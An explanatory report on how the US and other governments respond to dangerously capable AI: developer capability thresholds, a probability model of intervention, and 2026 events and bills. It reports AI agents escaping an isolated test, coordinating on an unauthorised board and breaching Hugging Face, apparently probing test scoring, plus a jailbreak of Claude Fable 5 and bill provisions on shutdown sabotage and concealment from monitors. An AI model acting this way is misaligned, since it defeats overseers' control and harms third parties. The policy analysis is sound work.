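# How governments would respond to dangerously capable AI

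## What is uncertain about how governments would respond?

Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI systems, have started to announce that some of their systems have abilities they class as dangerous. How governments would respond is an open question in AI governance, and many forecasts of AI risk depend on the answer. Some forecasters assume that governments will step in once the danger is plain, while others assume they will not.

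No government has faced an AI system that threatened its whole population, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from how governments have responded to lesser dangers, theories of why states look after their citizens, the history of other hazardous technologies, and simulated crises.

### Dangerous capability thresholds

A dangerous capability threshold is a level of ability above which a developer or government says a system needs extra safeguards. Companies have set most of these thresholds so far. Twelve frontier companies published voluntary safety frameworks in 2025, according to The Progressive's *An AI Threat Looms, and We Are Not Prepared* (2026).

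OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI systems that improve AI. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, a risk must be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either instantaneous or impossible to remedy before the company tracks it this way. The framework has two levels, which The Decoder describes as High and Critical. Models at the High level need safeguards before release, and those at the Critical level also need them during development.

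A model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity if, without human help, it can find previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and write working attacks on them. It also reaches that level if, given only a goal, it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target. In August 2026 OpenAI wrote that it could not rule out this level for its coming model, GPT-6 Astra, and on 1 September it declared the level reached. As evidence, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored 100% on a benchmark of known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI built a second test from 20 more recent flaws in V8, which is browser software. During that test Astra discovered and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In work led by human experts, it also broke out of a hardened browser and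 ran commands on the underlying machine. OpenAI released the model on 3 September with added safeguards and limited access to its strongest cyber abilities. OpenAI acknowledges in its *Safety overview* (2026) that Astra's written reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. CB-1 covers serious help towards known kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help towards novel ones. In its *System Card* (2026), the safety document released with Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September, Anthropic treated CB-1 as reached but not CB-2. Mowshowitz reported in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026) that the next model, Mythos 5.2, also fell short of CB-2.

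Automated AI research is harder to measure, because the danger lies partly in a trend that no test of a single model can show. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) describes two ways to meet the threshold in Anthropic's policy. One is a model that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost. The other is two years of progress at the old rate within one year, with AI plausibly responsible for a substantial part of the gain and further acceleration likely. Zinner reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic stated in a stock-market filing that it had met the threshold "based on what we expect from future models" and on its overall rate of progress. His newsletter credits a bot as co-author, but he quotes the filing directly. In the system card for Mythos 5.2, dated a day earlier, the company had written that the model did not meet the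 threshold. Zinner thinks both statements can be true, but Mowshowitz disputes the one about the model.

The measurements do not settle whether Anthropic has crossed the line. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from the private figures behind Anthropic's August report. METR considered it plausible that the company had crossed the line by mid-July, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned against that view. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported a separate METR estimate of 1.9, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said at the end of November that models could not yet build their successors without people, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*.

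Governments that rely on these thresholds depend on the companies that set them, and the companies can change them. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) records changes to its thresholds for automated research and novel weapons. Crossing a threshold also does not necessarily stop development. Anthropic has dropped its pledge to halt training at a threshold unless it could be certain of safety, Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Anthropic's current policy separates the company's own plans from stricter recommendations for the whole industry, which it "cannot commit to following" alone.

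### The parts of a government

These forecasts use "the government" as shorthand for several actors with different powers. The executive (in the United States, the president and departments such as Commerce) can act quickly, but a successor can undo its orders. A legislature can pass lasting rules and approve spending, but usually slowly. Regulators enforce those rules and need staff who understand the technology. Security services may see a powerful AI system as a threat, or as something their country must have before its rivals do. Courts can block actions by any of these bodies. States and provinces can legislate where the national government has not, though it can later override them.

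Government bodies in the United States took conflicting approaches to AI in 2026. The Commerce Department forced Anthropic to take two models offline in June, while the White House kept its own review of new models voluntary and Congress considered bills that went as far as a permanent ban on superintelligence, according to Axios in *3 ways leaders could avert an AI doomsday scenario*. In March, the administration had urged Congress to override state AI safety laws. The Progressive names California's Senate Bill 53 and New York's RAISE Act as the measures that come closest to dealing with catastrophic risk.

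The chance that a government acts depends on who has to agree. Suppose three bodies each have a 50% chance of backing a measure, independently of the others. If any one of them can impose it alone, the chance that it passes is 1 − 0.5³, or about 88%. If all three must consent, the chance is 0.5³, or about 13%.

### Four questions, with invented numbers

Suppose an AI system actually endangers the general population. Whether government would protect people from it can be split into four questions.

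- **Would they notice?** The people with authority to act have to believe that the danger is real. The developer may itself be late: Zinner quotes Anthropic's admission that it had in the past failed to identify a significant acceleration in its own work until afterwards.
- **Would they act in time?** The response lag, which runs from the first public sign of a danger to the day a binding measure takes effect, has to be shorter than the time the danger takes to become irreversible.
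- **Would they act for the public?** A government could act promptly to protect a favoured company, or its own hold on power.
- **Would the action work?** A prompt and well-meant measure can still fail, for instance if developers abroad carry on.

Each question presupposes a yes to the ones before it, so the probabilities are conditional and they multiply:

P(protection) = P(notice) × P(in time, given notice) × P(for the public, given both) × P(works, given all three)

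The figures below are invented to show how the split behaves. They estimate nothing.

| Question | Pessimist | Optimist | Pessimist's product with the optimist's answer on this row |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| In time | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.19 |
| For the public | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.16 |
| Works | 0.50 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| **Product** | **0.12** | **0.43** | |

The result depends most on timing. A pessimist who adopts only the optimist's view of timing goes from 0.12 to 0.19, and an optimist who adopts only the pessimist's falls from 0.43 to 0.27. Adopting the other's view on any other single row would change either result less. Noticing matters least because both already think it likely.

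Making the smallest factor certain would raise the product most, because raising a factor to 1 divides the product by that factor's previous value. For the pessimist, timing and effectiveness tie for smallest at 0.5, and making either certain would double the product to 0.24. The optimist's smallest factor is effectiveness, and making it certain would raise the product from 0.43 to 0.61.

### Objections to the chain

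Anyone can lower a product of probabilities like this one by adding stages. For example, the optimist's 0.8 for acting in time could be split into agreeing on a measure, finding the legal power for it and putting it into force. Each step sounds about 80% likely, but multiplying the three gives 0.51, which lowers the optimist's total from 0.43 to 0.27 although nothing in the world has changed. To stay consistent with the original 0.8, each step would need a probability of about 0.93, which few people would offer unprompted.

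People also tend to understate conditional probabilities. A government that has passed one stage is probably more competent than average, and should do better on the next. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that half of all governments are capable and pass each of four stages with probability 0.9, while the other half pass each with probability 0.3. The average pass rate at each stage is 0.6, and multiplying that four times gives a 0.13 chance of passing all four. The true chance is the average of 0.9⁴ and 0.3⁴, which is 0.33. The first estimate is too low by a factor of about two and a half because it ignores that governments that pass the early stages are more likely to be the capable ones.

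The last objection is that a good outcome may come without government. Developers may hold back, or the danger may turn out easier to contain than it looked. If q is the chance that things go well when government fails, the overall chance of a good outcome is P + (1 − P) × q, where P is the product from the table. With q at 0.5, the pessimist's 0.12 becomes 0.56 and the optimist's 0.43 becomes 0.71, which narrows the gap between them from 0.31 to 0.15. With q at 0.1, the figures are 0.21 and 0.48, and the gap is still 0.27.

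Some evidence suggests that q is above zero. OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development while it strengthened safeguards, and Anthropic put off training its next model by at least six weeks. But Semafor reported that the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind have both suggested that no company can slow down alone without regulators. So q depends partly on what governments do, and a badly aimed intervention could lower it.

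These objections are reasons not to treat 0.12 or 0.43 as a forecast. The split still helps show where people disagree, since two people with the same total may hold it for opposite reasons and want different remedies.

### What counts as the public interest

Here, a response in the public interest means government action that aims at the safety and welfare of the whole population and that the public can still correct. Good intentions are not enough if the public has no means of reversing a mistake.

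People dispute how to apply a cost-benefit test to AI, mostly because they disagree about the risk. Suppose a measure costs society C and would reduce the probability p of a loss L by a fraction e. The measure is worth its cost when p is greater than C ÷ (e × L). If the loss is 100 times the cost and the measure would halve the probability, the break-even point is 2%. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, puts the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%, Axios reported. At that probability, a government that does nothing has failed badly, but at one in a thousand, doing nothing is sound policy. A loss as large as extinction would push the break-even point far lower, so sceptics would have to argue that p is close to zero or that the measure would not work.

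People disagree in the same way about real events. Governments gave existential risk less attention at the 2025 AI summit in Paris, and Brookings' *Are AI existential risks real and what should we do about them* called this shift "all to the good" for the time being because it freed scarce resources for more urgent problems. Someone with Hubinger's estimate would see it as the start of the failure.

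Opinion divided similarly over the voluntary accord that AI executives signed at the White House in September 2026. The Korea Times' *AI's risks are no reason for panic* (2026) welcomed it as a useful start. Wheeler (2026), in *Trump's 'morally binding' AI pact is not enough*, objected that it lets the companies define the scope of their own oversight. His objection concerns the second half of the definition, because the public cannot correct rules that the companies set for themselves.

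### The range of expectations

What people want from governments and what they expect from them are separate matters, and the camps do not line up neatly.

President Trump opposes further limits on AI companies, arguing that the federal government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over them and that more limits would help China (Scripps News, *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*). The Korea Times is also wary of alarm, but asks Congress for confidential disclosure of dangerous capabilities and clearer liability. It attributes the year's rogue-AI incidents largely to oversight and engineering flaws that known security practices can mitigate. RealClearWorld's *Stop the AI Panic* (2026) likewise treats the risks as engineering and governance problems, to be solved with testing, outside audits and clear standards. In the table's terms,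 both put the chance that action works fairly high.

Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale technological risks, wants much more. He would make developers prove to someone who can refuse them permission that they can control a system before they build it. He has drawn support from across the political spectrum. Bernie Sanders and Steve Bannon both came to an assembly he convened in Washington.

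Commentators who disagree about the risk of extinction from AI can share a pessimism about governments. GZERO Media's *AI will kill us all. Or it won’t* is sceptical that AI will end humanity and supports regulation, but sees "not much" hope of getting it. The Progressive takes the extinction warnings seriously and complained in April 2026 that no government body had the power to shut down a dangerous system in an emergency. The Commerce Department's action against Anthropic two months later weakens that claim, but a single order against one company falls well short of a standing emergency power.

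Others expect governments to intervene forcefully once they see AI as a source of military power, whatever they think of its dangers. Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend, are certain that government will not intervene in time to matter, while others are equally certain that it will. This observation comes from conversations rather than a survey, so it can't be used to estimate how many hold each view. These researchers also disagree about whether intervention would improve humanity's chances.

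## What has the US federal government done so far?

By early December 2026 the US federal government had imposed a binding order on a frontier developer's models once, for 18 days in June. Its other safety measures towards frontier developers that year either gathered information or depended on the companies' consent. The Pentagon also classified Anthropic as a supply-chain risk, but after a dispute over mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, according to The AZB's *Anthropic Export Controls*. Congress had enacted none of the bills that would create standing powers over frontier developers. This record is the most direct evidence of how the government with authority over OpenAI, Anthropic and Google behaves when those companies report danger, but it is short, comes mostly from one president's term and contains no catastrophe.

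### Policy before 2026

In July 2023, the Biden administration obtained voluntary commitments from AI companies including OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies promised internal and external security testing and said they would work towards sharing information. After the 2024 election, only some of the 16 signatories that reporters contacted said outright that they would keep their promises, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

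Biden also signed an executive order in 2023 that required developers of the most powerful systems to report their safety test results to the government. Trump revoked it on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. He restored a form of government review in June 2026, but the new version is voluntary, as PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026) points out.

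### The June order on early access

The first trigger for federal action in 2026 was Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with an unusual ability to exploit software flaws. Anthropic released it in April only to selected partners, so that they could secure critical software. On 2 June, Trump signed an executive order that set up a voluntary system for developers to show their most capable models to the government before release. The order also created a cybersecurity clearinghouse and expanded the hiring of staff with AI skills.

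The signed order set the period of early access at a month, down from 90 days in an earlier draft, according to Defense One's *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order* (2026). *As fears of AI catastrophe magnify, Washington stirs, but mostly slumbers* (Sanger and Volz, The New York Times) calls the system "full of loopholes". For example, the system leaves out open-source models, which anyone can download and adapt.

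### Who suspended Claude Fable 5?

On 12 June, Anthropic received a letter ordering it to suspend access to two of its models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own foreign employees. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the letter. The two models share the same underlying technology, but Fable 5 has extra guardrails for public use, while Mythos 5 is for specialised users. Anthropic switched both models off for everyone because it had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, it told Roll Call's *AI companies would need 'kill switch' under new bipartisan bill* (2026).

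The department used export controls, which restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to foreigners. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) calls this an escalation in how the United States applies such controls to frontier AI.

The government's reason was a jailbreak, a way of getting round a model's safeguards. *White House lifts export control on Anthropic* (Gold, 2026) reported that Amazon had found what the government took to be a method of getting Mythos-level abilities out of Fable 5. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) disputed how much this mattered. Anthropic said the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. It also said the demonstration it reviewed turned up a few minor vulnerabilities that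 were already known and that other public models could find without any bypass. Anthropic complained that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It accepted that government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a process set out in statute and based on technical facts.

Anthropic had a commercial interest in playing down the flaw, and the government published too little for outsiders to judge which account was right. Anthropic had worked with the government and others to test Fable 5's safeguards in the weeks before launch, but officials acted on a finding from another company.

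The Commerce Department first let selected organisations use Mythos 5 again, then lifted the controls on both models on 30 June. According to The AZB, Anthropic agreed in return to step up its search for security risks, work with officials on security protocols for these and future models, and report malicious activity. The department kept the right to reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments. Around the same time, the White House asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 to a few government-approved partners. OpenAI objected to making such a process the long-term default.

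This case is the strongest evidence on record against the view that government will be too slow. A department acted without a new law, and a leading company complied on the day the order arrived. But the case is a weak precedent for stopping a dangerous system. The order restricted who could use the models, so a company able to check nationalities could have kept them running for Americans. A restriction on foreign users would also do little about a system that escapes its developer's control before release, which is roughly what happened at OpenAI a month later.

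### The Hugging Face breach

Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was running GPT-5.6 Sol together with a more capable model it had not yet released, in an internal test of their hacking ability. The test prompted the models to try advanced attacks inside an isolated environment, and they escaped it.

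Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and OpenAI publicly identified its models as the source on 21 July. The agents had reached a limited set of internal datasets and several service credentials, according to Fox News' *AI kill switch bill could shut down rogue models*. Hugging Face found no evidence that they had altered its public models.

The coordination among the agents was more alarming than the damage. METR, which investigated the incident, reported in August that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Early coverage, such as Tom's Hardware's *Bipartisan bill would require kill switches on the most powerful AI models*, said the models were looking for the answers to the test, but METR thought they were mainly trying to find out how the scoring worked.

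Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July, two days after OpenAI's disclosure. The copy of the bill on Lieu's website carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, three days before Hugging Face made the attack public. The breach gave the bill its political support and prominence, but it can't have been the reason for drafting it. The two-day gap is therefore weak evidence of how quickly Congress can write a law in response to an incident.

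The executive branch did less in public. Sanger and Volz, writing about two months after the breach, found "almost no substantive response" in Washington to the summer's warnings. Former officials told them that some officials wanted to do more but did not want to cross the president. On 15 September, 61 days after Hugging Face's disclosure, Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal cited the rogue agents in a letter pressing for a vote on their bill for a federal programme to assess and monitor AI systems. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) describes the letter as one of several bipartisan efforts that month.

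### The calls for a slowdown

After the breach, more than 1,300 computer scientists signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the industry to slow down and the government to step in. The letter deliberately echoed Albert Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt about nuclear weapons. In September, researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and warned publicly that AI could kill everyone within a decade.

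On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of development across the industry, and cooperating internationally. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk of xAI agreed with the call for a slower pace, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026).

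Trump rejected it within two days. He called the idea that AI would take over and destroy the world a "hoax", and asked when an industry's leaders had ever called for regulation that could bankrupt them. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, dismissed Coxon's warnings as a coordinated media operation meant to bring about onerous regulation. House Speaker Mike Johnson said AI legislation could not be rushed, and the House was about to recess until after the November elections.

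Agreement among the heads of several leading developers was not enough to move the president or the House leadership towards binding rules. It is reasonable to be suspicious of companies that ask for regulation, since established firms can often bear the cost more easily than newcomers. But the danger could still be real, and the suspicion applies less well to Coxon, who had given up his job. One company's interests also can't explain all 1,300 signatories.

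### The White House Accord

The administration's main response was the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Trump signed it on 29 September, 17 days after Amodei's essay, with leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI, and he ordered federal agencies to use the term the same day.

*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the Accord's four layers of control. First, a company monitors its models during training and use for dangerous abilities and for alignment. This includes making sure they do not hack into other systems. Second, an internal team checks that the monitoring works and that the company fixes the problems it finds. Third, an independent external auditor assesses the same controls. Fourth, a committee of independent board members receives reports from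 all these groups and oversees the fixes.

The Accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though it leaves open turning these steps into law later. Trump called it "morally binding". The companies already did or had already promised some of the measures, according to KIOS's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The 2023 commitments also included internal and external testing. The audit structure is the main new element, and it could be an improvement because an auditor who reports to independent directors is harder to ignore than a company's own safety staff. But none of the four layers gives the government or the public a right to see what the auditor finds.

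Academics disagreed about the Accord. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, thought it balanced regulation with the freedom to innovate, including in safety. His colleague Robin Jia doubted that self-policing deserved so much faith after the hacking incidents. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center, a research centre on technology and society, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks.

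The Accord initially had few deadlines that anyone could check. On 3 December, 65 days after the signing, administration officials met company representatives and set some, as CNA (2026) reported. The companies agreed that by 31 December they would form internal monitoring teams, hire external auditors, and announce a process for controls that keep models out of systems they should not enter. They also committed to having minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027, and will "aim to" have their board committees meet by then to review compliance.

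If the companies meet these dates, the auditors will be in place 168 days after Hugging Face disclosed the breach, and the minimum standards 199 days after. That is slow for an industry that releases new models every few months, but it would still be sooner than anything Congress has managed. Whether the companies meet the dates will be a fairly clear test of whether voluntary control works.

### Two task forces

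Trump created the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October, five days after the Accord. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the force, which reports to Trump and his chief of staff, according to AP's *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). Bloomberg's *US task force to report on AI risks and government oversight* reported that the force has 120 days to assess the risks of AI and the federal government's responsibility for them. If the 120 days began on the day of the announcement, its report is due on 1 February 2027, 200 days after Hugging Face's disclosure.

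The Force's charter limits what the report is likely to recommend. Officials told reporters that the Force would defer to industry as the main manager of risk, according to Hindustan Times' *US intelligence chief Jay Clayton named Trump's AI czar*. It will review how the government learns of hacks, breaches and other incidents, and suggest ways to strengthen the federal response under existing powers. This review of reporting is useful because officials learned of both the Fable jailbreak and the Hugging Face breach from companies. But because the Force is confined to existing powers, it is unlikely to propose a new one, such as a licence to train frontier models. The charter allows an extension beyond 120 days, or a transfer of the work to a permanent agency.

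The Justice Department set up its own task force in a 13 October memorandum and announced it on 5 November. Bracewell's *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force* (2026) lists six functions. The task force organises civil and criminal enforcement involving AI, prevents overlap between investigations, and recommends enforcement priorities. It acts as the department's link to the Super Intelligence Force, takes over an earlier unit that challenged state AI laws, and writes guidance on prosecution and compliance.

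The task force's stated targets are foreign states, criminal organisations, and people or companies engaged in fraud or other unlawful conduct, so it deals mainly with people who misuse AI. It would not cover a developer that loses control of a system without breaking any law. The law firm Bracewell says prosecutors may have to notify the task force before they open an investigation, seek charges or settle a case, which could slow them down.

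### The AI Kill Switch Act

The most specific federal proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), or H.R. 9917. It covers any system developed with computing power that would cost more than $100 million at US cloud prices. It also covers any company that operates such a system, offers it to others, and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. Systems operated or offered only for personal, academic or non-commercial use are exempt. The Secretary of Homeland Security would revise these definitions within 90 days of enactment and every year after.

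A covered company would have to keep the technical ability to stop its system from running, cut off particular users or all of them, and shut the system down. It would also have to report a "covered incident" to the department within 15 days of becoming aware of it. The bill lists four kinds:

- Sabotage of a lawful instruction to shut the system down, or interference with one.
- Unintended conduct by the system that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in economic damage.
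- Concealment by the system of its abilities, intentions or actions from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
- A loss-of-control scenario, in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend.

Once the Secretary, after consulting the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence, determines that an incident has occurred, the Secretary may order a proportionate response, up to a complete shutdown. The company must preserve the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) and its activity records, warn users as far as is practical, and confirm that it has complied. The department then verifies compliance by audit or inspection and reports to Congress.

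The company has 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, but the order stays in force in the meantime. If the Secretary does not answer within five days, the request fails. The company may also go to a federal appeals court within 60 days. Breaking the Act's general rules would cost up to $2 million a day, and defying a shutdown order up to $20 million a day, in both cases after notice and a hearing. For a company that earns $500 million a year from its system, 25 days at the maximum $20 million penalty would equal a year of that revenue. A company that earns more than about $7.3 billion a year takes in more than $20 million a day, so the largest developers could afford to defy an order for some time. The Attorney General could also take companies that defy an order to court.

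Covered incidents include only events "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses. The exclusion is sensible because testers try to provoke sabotage and concealment, and every successful test might otherwise become a reportable incident. But the Hugging Face attack began in a structured test. Tom's Hardware concluded that an identical event would not appear to trigger the emergency power, and Fox News thought it probably would not.

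A lawyer for the government could counter that the exclusion no longer applied by the time the agents reached Hugging Face, because the bill's definitions require red-teaming to take place "in a controlled environment" and the agents had left theirs. But the phrase "other structured testing", which the bill doesn't define, seems to cover OpenAI's evaluation whether or not the agents stayed inside it. Congress could remove the doubt by excluding only events that remain within the test environment.

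A possible second gap concerns models that a company has not released. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the breach involved an unreleased OpenAI model, whereas the bill covers systems offered to third parties. The bill's text is less clear, because it requires a company to offer a system to others but defines the system only by computing cost. A company that qualifies through one product may therefore be responsible for its unreleased models too. Under either reading, the bill would not cover a newcomer with no revenue in the previous year.

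Even a corrected version would have done little to stop this attack, which lasted three days and ended before Hugging Face disclosed it. The emergency power also applies only after an incident. If a developer announced that a model had crossed a dangerous capability threshold, but the model had not yet done any harm or evaded any control, the Secretary could not use this Act to order a shutdown.

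### Bills that would act earlier

The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would allow the government to act before an incident. Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced it on 23 July, the same day as the AI Kill Switch Act. Developers of frontier models would have to publish information about them, write plans for severe risks, report safety incidents and submit to independent review, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). A new under secretary of commerce would license the reviewers. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a company's AI development if the company's actions presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", with civil or criminal penalties for refusal. Because this power covers development, it could apply to a dangerous model that the company has not yet released. Its use would depend heavily on how officials and courts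 interpret "imminent", since a danger that builds up over months of automated research might never look imminent on any one day.

Senators John Thune, the Republican leader, Ted Cruz, who chairs the Commerce Committee, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, are negotiating a draft AI bill. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the draft would create a duty of care, requiring developers to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could also block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and the company could challenge the decision in federal court. By mid-September, the negotiators had published no text and were still discussing how much power the government should have and who should run the tests. A power to block releases would not cover harm that a model does during internal testing.

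Both proposals would override some state laws, which has become a main obstacle. In November, Trahan proposed changes to the FRONTIER Act that would preserve stricter state rules. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would also add audits and disclosure for AI systems that help build their successors, and that Obernolte had not agreed to the changes.

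Other proposals range from mild to drastic. Representatives Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler announced a bill that would have a federal standards agency write guidelines for tracking and controlling AI agents. Senator John Kennedy proposed a kill switch that companies would control themselves. Senator Bernie Sanders proposed a permanent ban on superintelligence, which a summary of his bill defines to include systems that match human cognitive performance.

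None of these bills had become law by early December 2026. The AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee on 26 November. Eleven less contentious bills on topics such as research cleared a House committee in July, but none had reached the floor by mid-September. On 4 December, AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI's worst harms* (2026) found no clear consensus on the core ideas for a final law.

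### After the midterm elections

Democrats won both chambers in the elections of 3 November. When the new Congress meets in January, they will hold at least 259 House seats to the Republicans' 173, and 56 Senate seats to 44. Lieu will be the fourth-ranking Democrat in the House, which should help his bill reach a vote.

The new Democratic majorities can't pass a safety law alone. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so even if all 56 Democrats agree, they will need at least four Republicans. Trump could then veto the bill. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of those voting in each chamber. If everyone votes, that is 290 representatives and 67 senators, so the 259 Democrats in the House would need 31 Republicans to join them, and the 56 in the Senate would need 11.

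A congressional majority can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and decide which bills reach the floor without the president's agreement. Lau and colleagues describe Democrats as eager to use these powers. More than two dozen House members from both parties have also formed an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus, which is meant to investigate the causes of AI incidents and advise Congress on its response. Congress can use these tools to find out what is happening inside a company, but not to stop it.

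Lawmakers can also attach measures to a bill that the president is unlikely to veto. By the end of November, the leaders of both parties in the House supported adding restrictions on advanced chips to the annual defence bill to keep computing power from China. On 16 November, the Commerce Department issued an interim rule with a similar purpose, on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in data centres abroad. The federal government finds it easier to agree on binding rules about a foreign rival than on rules for US companies.

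### The administration's case and its critics

The administration's main argument is that restrictions would give China the lead. Trump was asked in September whether he worried about human extinction from AI, and he answered that his concern was the position the country would be in if it failed to win. Clayton made the argument more carefully, telling reporters that coming second would increase the risks, particularly from adversaries, while being first would better enable the country to deal with them.

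Clayton's argument has some force. A country with a comfortable lead can give up part of it to work on safety, and a country that is behind has less room to do so. But this helps only if the leading country does give up some of its lead, and Trump has talked mainly about keeping it. Being first also helps more against a hostile government that wants to use AI for cyberattacks than against the risk of developers losing control of their own systems, where the leading country may just lose control sooner.

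The other argument is that companies should police themselves. The Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, has said that "the people at the labs" must accept responsibility, and he dismissed AI leaders' warnings about existential risk as alarmist. Defenders of self-regulation can argue that it is faster. Six companies signed the Accord 17 days after Amodei's essay, while the AI Kill Switch Act was still in committee after four months, and a treaty with China would presumably take even longer. But speed matters less if a signatory can drop its promise without legal penalty. Senator Elizabeth Warren and other critics say the industry's conduct has shown that its leaders can't be trusted to police themselves.

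Competition with China explains why Washington has refused a pause better than it explains why audits remain voluntary, because some lawmakers who oppose a slowdown still support binding rules. Brett Guthrie, a Republican, and Lieu both rejected a slowdown in October. Guthrie argued that a global pause would be hard to enforce and that China would not stop. Yet both backed a mandatory kill switch, according to MeriTalk's *Lawmakers Say Slowing Down AI Development Is Not an Option*. Representative Sam Liccardo has named disclosure and outside audits as rules that both large developers and safety advocates support.

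Sanger and Volz contrast this restraint with the years after the 11 September 2001 attacks, when Vice President Dick Cheney held that the government must act on even a 1% chance of a terrorist nuclear weapon. They acknowledge that many computer scientists consider the AI warnings overblown. Cheney's doctrine is also open to question, since a government that acts on every 1% risk will often act wrongly.

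### The measures by type

In the table below, informational measures collect or coordinate knowledge, voluntary ones rely on a company's consent, and binding ones have legal force. The intervals show the order of events but don't prove that one caused the next.

| Type | Measure | Date (2026) | Earlier event and interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informational | Super Intelligence Force | 4 October | Accord, 5 days |
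| Informational, though it coordinates enforcement of existing law | Justice Department task force | 13 October | Super Intelligence Force, 9 days |
| Voluntary | Early government access to new models | 2 June | Claude Mythos Preview, 1 to 2 months |
| Voluntary | Request to limit the release of GPT-5.6 | June | None identified |
| Voluntary | White House Accord | 29 September | Amodei's essay, 17 days |
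| Voluntary | Dates for carrying out the Accord | 3 December | Accord, 65 days |
| Binding | Export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June | Amazon's jailbreak report, interval not public |
| Binding, aimed at Chinese developers | Interim rule on renting restricted chips abroad | 16 November | None identified |
| Binding if enacted | AI Kill Switch Act | Introduced 23 July | OpenAI's disclosure, 2 days (drafted earlier) |
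| Binding if enacted | FRONTIER Act | Introduced 23 July | OpenAI's disclosure, 2 days (grew out of a June draft) |
| Binding if enacted | Senate draft on blocking releases | Reported 11 September | Hugging Face's disclosure, 57 days |

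## Have other governments responded differently?

By early December 2026, no government outside the United States was publicly known to have ordered a frontier developer to withdraw a model because of its dangerous abilities. The European Union has broader legal powers over these companies than the United States, but had so far used them only to ask questions. The United Kingdom has a respected testing body but no law that lets it act on the results. China decides which AI services may reach its public, mainly based on their content. The US export controls of June therefore stand out, but the rest of the US record looks fairly typical.

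### The European Union

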